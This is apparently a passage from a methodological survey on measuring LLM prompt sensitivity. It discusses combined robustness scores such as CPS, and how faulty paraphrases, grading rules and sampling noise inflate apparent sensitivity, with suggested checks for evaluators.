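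Sadrieh compares training methods using a frontier of average score and variance. For Llama 3.2 1B, the frontier consists of Prompt-DARE, Prompt-TIES, shuffled templates and one template at a time. Shuffling is on it only because its variance is 0.0004 lower than with one template at a time, although its average score is 1.8 points worse. Almost nobody would accept that trade, and the 0.0004 difference might disappear with another draw of test questions. Sadrieh therefore also marks which methods are statistically indistinguishable from the best on each measure.

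A frontier can also include a model that fails consistently. On FinQA, the frontier contains Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its performance and Llama 3.1 8B because it has the highest $R$. An evaluator could set a minimum performance, or plot the worst-case score instead of $R$, since a model can't get a high worst-case score by failing consistently.

### Combining the scores into one number

Mizrahi and colleagues propose different scores for different uses, including one that combines performance and robustness. They start with the columns. If $A_j$ is a model's accuracy on the whole dataset with instruction template $j$, then

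$$\text{MaxP} = \max_j A_j \qquad\qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j$$

$$\text{Sat} = 1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP}) \qquad\qquad \text{CPS} = \text{Sat} \times \text{MaxP}$$

MaxP, the maximum performance, is for developers who will build one fixed template into a product and can look for the best one. AvgP, the average performance, is for companies that want to show how a new model performs across paraphrases. Sat, the saturation, is high when the average template is nearly as good as the best. CPS, the combined performance score, is for choosing a model for a platform with many tasks or a chatbot whose users write their own prompts.

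For the small table, MaxP is 0.75 and AvgP is 0.55, so the saturation is 0.8 and the combined score (CPS) is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A model that is always wrong correctly gets a CPS of 0, because its saturation is a perfect 1 but its MaxP is 0.

The choice of score mattered in the experiments. On one task, finding a rhyming word, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B had the highest MaxP of the 16 models, 0.74, but their average performance was only 0.17 and 0.15. For most tasks, the top three models on the benchmark's original wording were not the top three on average or maximum performance.

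A score that combines accuracy and robustness does not show how much each contributed. Falcon's combined score on the rhyming task is 0.43 × 0.74 = 0.32. A model with an accuracy of 0.32 under every template would have a saturation of 1 and the same combined score. A developer who can use one fixed template would do better with Falcon, which gets 74% of the answers right with its best template, compared with 32% for the other model. If users write their own prompts, the other model is better, because Falcon averages only 17% across templates.

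CPS can also fall when a model improves. Suppose a model's average accuracy over 240 templates (AvgP) is 0.17 and its accuracy on the best template (MaxP) is 0.60, which gives a CPS of 0.34. If its accuracy on that template rises to 0.74 and nothing else changes, the average hardly moves, but saturation drops from 0.57 to 0.43 and CPS falls to 0.32. A gain on the best template can lower CPS once MaxP is more than about halfway between AvgP and 1.

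All four scores use whole-dataset accuracies, so they also miss variation that cancels out between questions. Replacing MaxP with the best-case score would fix this, but the result would depend more on the number of templates.

The worst-case score also combines performance and robustness, since a model must be both accurate and consistent to do well on it. Unlike a product such as CPS, it is easy to interpret when answers are either right or wrong. But it doesn't distinguish low ability from inconsistency. A worst-case score of 0.25 could belong to a model that always solves the same quarter of the questions, or to one that solves every question under most prompts but fails three quarters of them at least once.

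Mizrahi and colleagues mainly recommend matching the score to the use, which works well for a company that knows how it will use a model. A public leaderboard serves readers with different needs, so it is safer to report the mean accuracy, worst-case score, best-case score and number of prompts. Readers can then calculate $R$ and, for right-or-wrong tasks, the share of solvable questions that a model gets right under every prompt.

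## Whether the variation comes from the wording: changed meaning, grading errors and sampling noise

A robustness score counts every change in a question's result as an effect of the wording, even if a rewrite changed what was asked, the scoring rule graded one form of reply incorrectly, or the model answered differently by chance. All three usually make a model look less robust than it is, because they raise the range and the variance and lower the worst-case score. The range and the worst-case score are again affected most, especially with many prompts.

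### How researchers check that a rewrite keeps the meaning

Faghih and colleagues tested every paraphrase automatically in two ways. GPT-4.1 mini, which had also written the paraphrases, checked whether each one asked for exactly the same information as the original. A smaller model then checked for entailment, meaning that one text follows from another, and a paraphrase passed only if the entailment held in both directions. A one-way test could miss added details. For example, "Which river flows through Vienna and Budapest?" covers everything in "Which river flows through Vienna?", but not the reverse.

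Human annotators then compared about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues checked the four changes most likely to damage a question: typos, split words, merged words, and the deletion of small words such as "of" and "to". Splitting "greater than", for example, can break a question's logic. They used GPT-5 to judge 2,400 altered questions, and it found that five (0.2%) had lost crucial information.

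The 99.8% figure comes from GPT-5's labels alone and may be too high. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. If GPT-5 also approved nearly all of that sample, then nearly all of the 6% that didn't match were questions the experts considered damaged.

Even a small error rate adds up over many prompts. If each rewrite independently has a probability $e$ of changing the correct answer, the chance that a question with $n$ rewrites has at least one faulty one is

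$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per rewrite | 5 rewrites | 10 rewrites | 35 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 51% |
| 8% | 34% | 57% | 95% |

If a model answers every intact question correctly and every faulty one incorrectly, the percentages in the table are its average range, and its worst-case score is one minus that range. With ten rewrites and an error rate of 2%, the worst-case score is 0.82, although mean accuracy is 0.98 and the average variance is below 0.02.

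The actual effect of faulty paraphrases on scores is probably smaller. Errors tend to cluster on questions that are hard to paraphrase, and a slightly altered question often has the same answer. When Faghih and colleagues repeated their validation with several stricter judges, their conclusions didn't change. Faulty paraphrases are therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop on TruthfulQA, but they could account for a few points of it.

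Strict checks can also bias the result the other way, because they remove unusual but valid wordings along with the faulty ones. The prompts that remain may be easier than what real users write. Faghih and colleagues therefore describe their paraphrases as a conservative lower bound on the variety of real wording.

### Unsolvable templates, typos and shuffled tables

A template can keep the meaning of a question and still not give a model enough information to produce the expected answer. In TREC, a dataset for sorting questions by the type of answer they require, one template has the model name the type of answer required by "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The expected reply is "other location", and a model that hasn't seen the list of labels has almost no chance of producing that phrase. Sadrieh removed such templates by hand because they lower every model's worst-case score and make models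 look more sensitive to wording than they are.

Adding one unsolvable prompt to the small table of four questions and five prompts shows the size of the effect:

| | Five prompts | With an unsolvable sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Average range | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Worst-case score | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average variance | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The worst-case score is now 0, as it would be for any other model. Evaluators should read prompts before removing them, as Sadrieh did, and not remove them just because the scores are low. Otherwise they could delete every wording on which a model scores poorly and report that the model is robust.

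Typos are a borderline case. They meet the Brittlebench definition of equivalence, since the correct answer stays the same and a reader can usually still work out the question. Romanou and colleagues also kept typos out of equations. But a prompt in which half the words could get a typo poorly represents how another person would phrase the question. It tests how well a model handles damaged text, which is useful to know but should be scored separately from paraphrasing.

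Shuffling a table, as ToRR does, keeps all the facts in it, so most questions have the same answer afterwards. The exceptions are questions about position, such as "Which city is in the last row?" A model that reads the shuffled table correctly will give a new answer, and a scorer using the old reference answer will mark it wrong. An evaluator can leave out position questions or work out a new reference answer for each layout.

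### A scoring rule that failed on one prompt

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a serious grading error in their own tests on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One of their five prompts asked the model to reason step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. Measured accuracy collapsed on this prompt, but two repairs brought most of it back:

| Model | Average of the other four prompts | Reasoning prompt, original rule | After searching the reply | After forcing a final letter |
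|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |

The original rule accepted a reply only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. Replies to the reasoning prompt tended to begin with words such as "The" or "Let" and give the letter inside a sentence. All five models scored below 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, which strongly suggested that the grading rule was causing the low scores.

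The first repair searched the existing replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is B" and recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average. The second added a request for the final answer to the end of each reply and allowed the model to produce only A, B, C or D. This recovered 102%, so the reasoning prompt was in fact slightly better than the others. (It isn't purely a regrading, because the model generates one new letter.)

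The choice of repair still matters for Qwen2.5 7B. Some of its replies became repetitive and reached the length limit, which interfered with the search. The reasoning prompt looks 19 points worse than the other prompts with one repair and equally good with the other.

Random grading errors affect a few cells in each row, but a fault like this affects a whole column. Under the original rule, Qwen2.5 7B's worst-case score over the five prompts could not have exceeded 0.104, no matter how well it did on the other four prompts.

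### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a grading artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such faults explain much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and graded the answers in two ways.

The older way to grade answers uses fixed rules. On multiple-choice questions, the rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of grading a written reply. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counts the words the reply shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". The alternative is a *model judge*. Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the reference and the reply, and labeled the reply as matching the reference or not.

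The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge. With the fixed rule, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged accuracies. Twelve values that far apart must have a standard deviation of at least 0.03, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

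Model rankings became more stable too. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and, less sharply, from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues' main result for GPQA is 0.90, but that includes three commercial models that had no score under the fixed rule.

A model judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a fixed rule that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

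Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence supports this for accuracy on whole datasets, but their own human grading shows considerable variation on single questions. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The average range in the last column is the share of questions with mixed results:

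| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 0.12 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 0.14 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 0.20 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 0.32 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 0.34 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 0.48 |
| All six | | 73% | 0.27 |

Hua and colleagues interpret the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but it also means that more than a quarter of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed, yet its result changed on 14% of the questions the students graded. The 88% on SimpleQA is less impressive than it looks because most of the stable results were probably failures. GPT-4.1 mini answered only about 16% of the questions correctly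 in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

Some of the remaining variation may come from grading. The students agreed less on NarrativeQA than on the other benchmarks, and one inconsistent grade among the twelve for a question can create a false range of 1.

Later studies indirectly address the argument made by Hua and colleagues. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, and graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They still found large drops in the share of questions that models answered correctly under every wording. Better grading therefore removes a lot of false sensitivity, but some real sensitivity remains.

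A scoring rule can also hide variation. For the models that Sadrieh trained on shuffled templates, comparing the options' probabilities instead of using Rouge-L nearly halved the variance for Qwen3 0.6B but raised it by almost half for Llama 3.2 1B. Comparing probabilities, the kind of rule that exaggerated sensitivity in Hua and colleagues' tests, can therefore make a model look steadier than its written answers are.

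Model judges can also be sensitive to wording, since they too work from a prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduced a benchmark to measure this sensitivity. Hua and colleagues found that replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge hardly changed their results, but they did not vary the judge's instructions.

### Why one run per prompt can't separate wording from chance

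When a model chooses its words partly at random, its result can change by chance alone. Suppose two models each answer a question under ten wordings. Model A has an 80% chance of being right under every wording, while Model B is always right under eight of them and always wrong under the other two. After one run per wording, both models would typically have about eight right answers and two wrong ones. A's expected range, the difference between its highest and lowest scores across the wordings, is 0.89 even though the wording has no effect on it.

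Running the identical prompt repeatedly distinguishes A from B. B gives the same result every time, while two runs of A give different results 32% of the time.

The repeats also provide a baseline to subtract. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with one wording and 50% of the time with another. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50. Two runs with the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the better wording and 50% of the time for the worse one, an average of 34%. Only the difference is due to the wording:

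$$\underbrace{0.50}_{\text{different wordings}} - \underbrace{0.34}_{\text{same wording}} = \underbrace{0.16}_{\text{effect of wording}}$$

The disagreement between different wordings is ProSA's PromptSensiScore, so this measure is a noise-corrected version of that score. Halving each number gives the corresponding variance. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.17 comes from chance and 0.08 from wording. An evaluator who ran each prompt only once would have attributed all 0.25 to the wording.

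The range has no such exact correction. The best available method is to compare the average range over ten wordings with the average range over ten runs of one wording. If these are 0.45 and 0.30, wording probably matters, but the difference of 0.15 isn't the range due to wording, because a question that already has a range of 1 by chance can't show any further effect. Worst-case scores need the same comparison, between the share of questions a model gets right under all ten wordings and the share it gets right in all ten runs of one wording.

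### How large the noise is

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a model's scores into *data noise*, from differences in difficulty between questions, and *prediction noise*, from different answers to the same question. The formula has the same form as Brittlebench's, but Wang mostly gets the different answers by rerunning the model instead of changing the prompt.

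In comparisons between two models on the same questions, Wang found that prediction noise (randomness in the sampled answers) was usually larger than data noise (from the choice of questions) at ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On 500 competition problems, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Much of the variation in a single-run robustness test could therefore be noise, at least at these temperatures.

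Prediction noise can be measured by running the whole benchmark several times, calculating the variance for each question, and averaging those variances. This is much better than the most obvious method, comparing the runs' average scores, which Wang shows is very imprecise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the question-by-question estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller.

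*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that differences between runs of the same model account for 10% to 34% of the variance in output on creative tasks, and that this variance can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt when each prompt is run only once.

### What a temperature of zero does and doesn't fix

Many of the studies use greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) to avoid sampling noise. This removes most of the randomness, but not necessarily all. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied between runs at a temperature of zero, and commercial providers seldom guarantee that the same request will produce the same reply.

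A temperature of zero can also exaggerate small effects. If a rewording lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49%, and there is only one alternative, the model switches from always right to always wrong. The range of scores is then 1, although a user with ordinary settings would hardly notice the difference. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends collecting 4 to 16 answers per example and reporting the decoding method, because it can change how models rank.

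The 24 configurations in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study of robustness and task performance are 12 prompts, each run at two temperatures, so a model's outputs can become less consistent without any change in wording. Their data could give a rough baseline for how much of the inconsistency is unrelated to the prompt, using the share of questions on which the same prompt led to different answers at the two temperatures.

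### Testing whether a rewording changed the answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, turn the comparison with repeated runs into a statistical test. It needs no reference answers:

1. Collect several replies to the original prompt and several to the reworded one.
2. Measure how similar in meaning the original prompt's replies are to one another. This is the baseline.
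3. Measure how similar they are to the reworded prompt's replies, and calculate how far this set of similarities differs from the baseline.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two prompts many times and repeat the calculation. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the rewording probably had an effect.

They applied the test to paraphrases with nine models and counted how often the difference was significant at the 5% level. The share was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 33% for Gemma 2 9B. If paraphrasing had no effect, we would still expect about 5% of the differences to be significant, which matches the result for GPT-3.5.

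Rauba and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are more robust, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-2, an old and very limited model, had a share of 18%, lower than Llama 3.1 8B's, and for several models the share varied by 20 to 30 percentage points between repetitions of the experiment. The test also measures changes in meaning rather than correctness, so a reply can count as significantly changed and still be right.

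The same shuffling works for right-or-wrong scores, but it takes many runs to tell whether the wording affects a single question. If a model is right in nine of ten runs with one wording and five of ten with another, shuffling the 20 results produces a gap at least that large 14% of the time, so the difference could be chance. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more reliable, so evaluators can usually estimate how much wording matters overall without knowing which questions it affects.

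### Checks for a reported robustness score

These checks would let a reader judge how much of a reported score is due to the wording:

- People read a random sample of the rewrites and report the error rate for each kind of change. The evaluators then recalculate the score without the rewrites that failed.
- The evaluators publish every model's accuracy on every prompt. If one prompt is far below the others for all models, or below random guessing, they read the replies before calculating a range.
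- They publish the exact scoring rule and keep the complete replies, as Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend, so that others can regrade them. A second grading method shows how much the score depends on the first.
- Someone checks by hand the questions on which only one prompt gave a different result, because a single error there determines the whole range. A sample of the unanimous questions is worth checking too, since grading errors can also hide a change.
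- The evaluators calculate the same measure over repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, with the same number of answers and the same temperature.

Correcting an average variance or a PromptSensiScore doesn't require repeating every run. Rerunning 400 randomly chosen questions once, each with a randomly chosen prompt, estimates the baseline disagreement to within about 5 percentage points. A baseline for the range or the worst-case score takes more runs, because the same prompt has to be run as many times as there were wordings.
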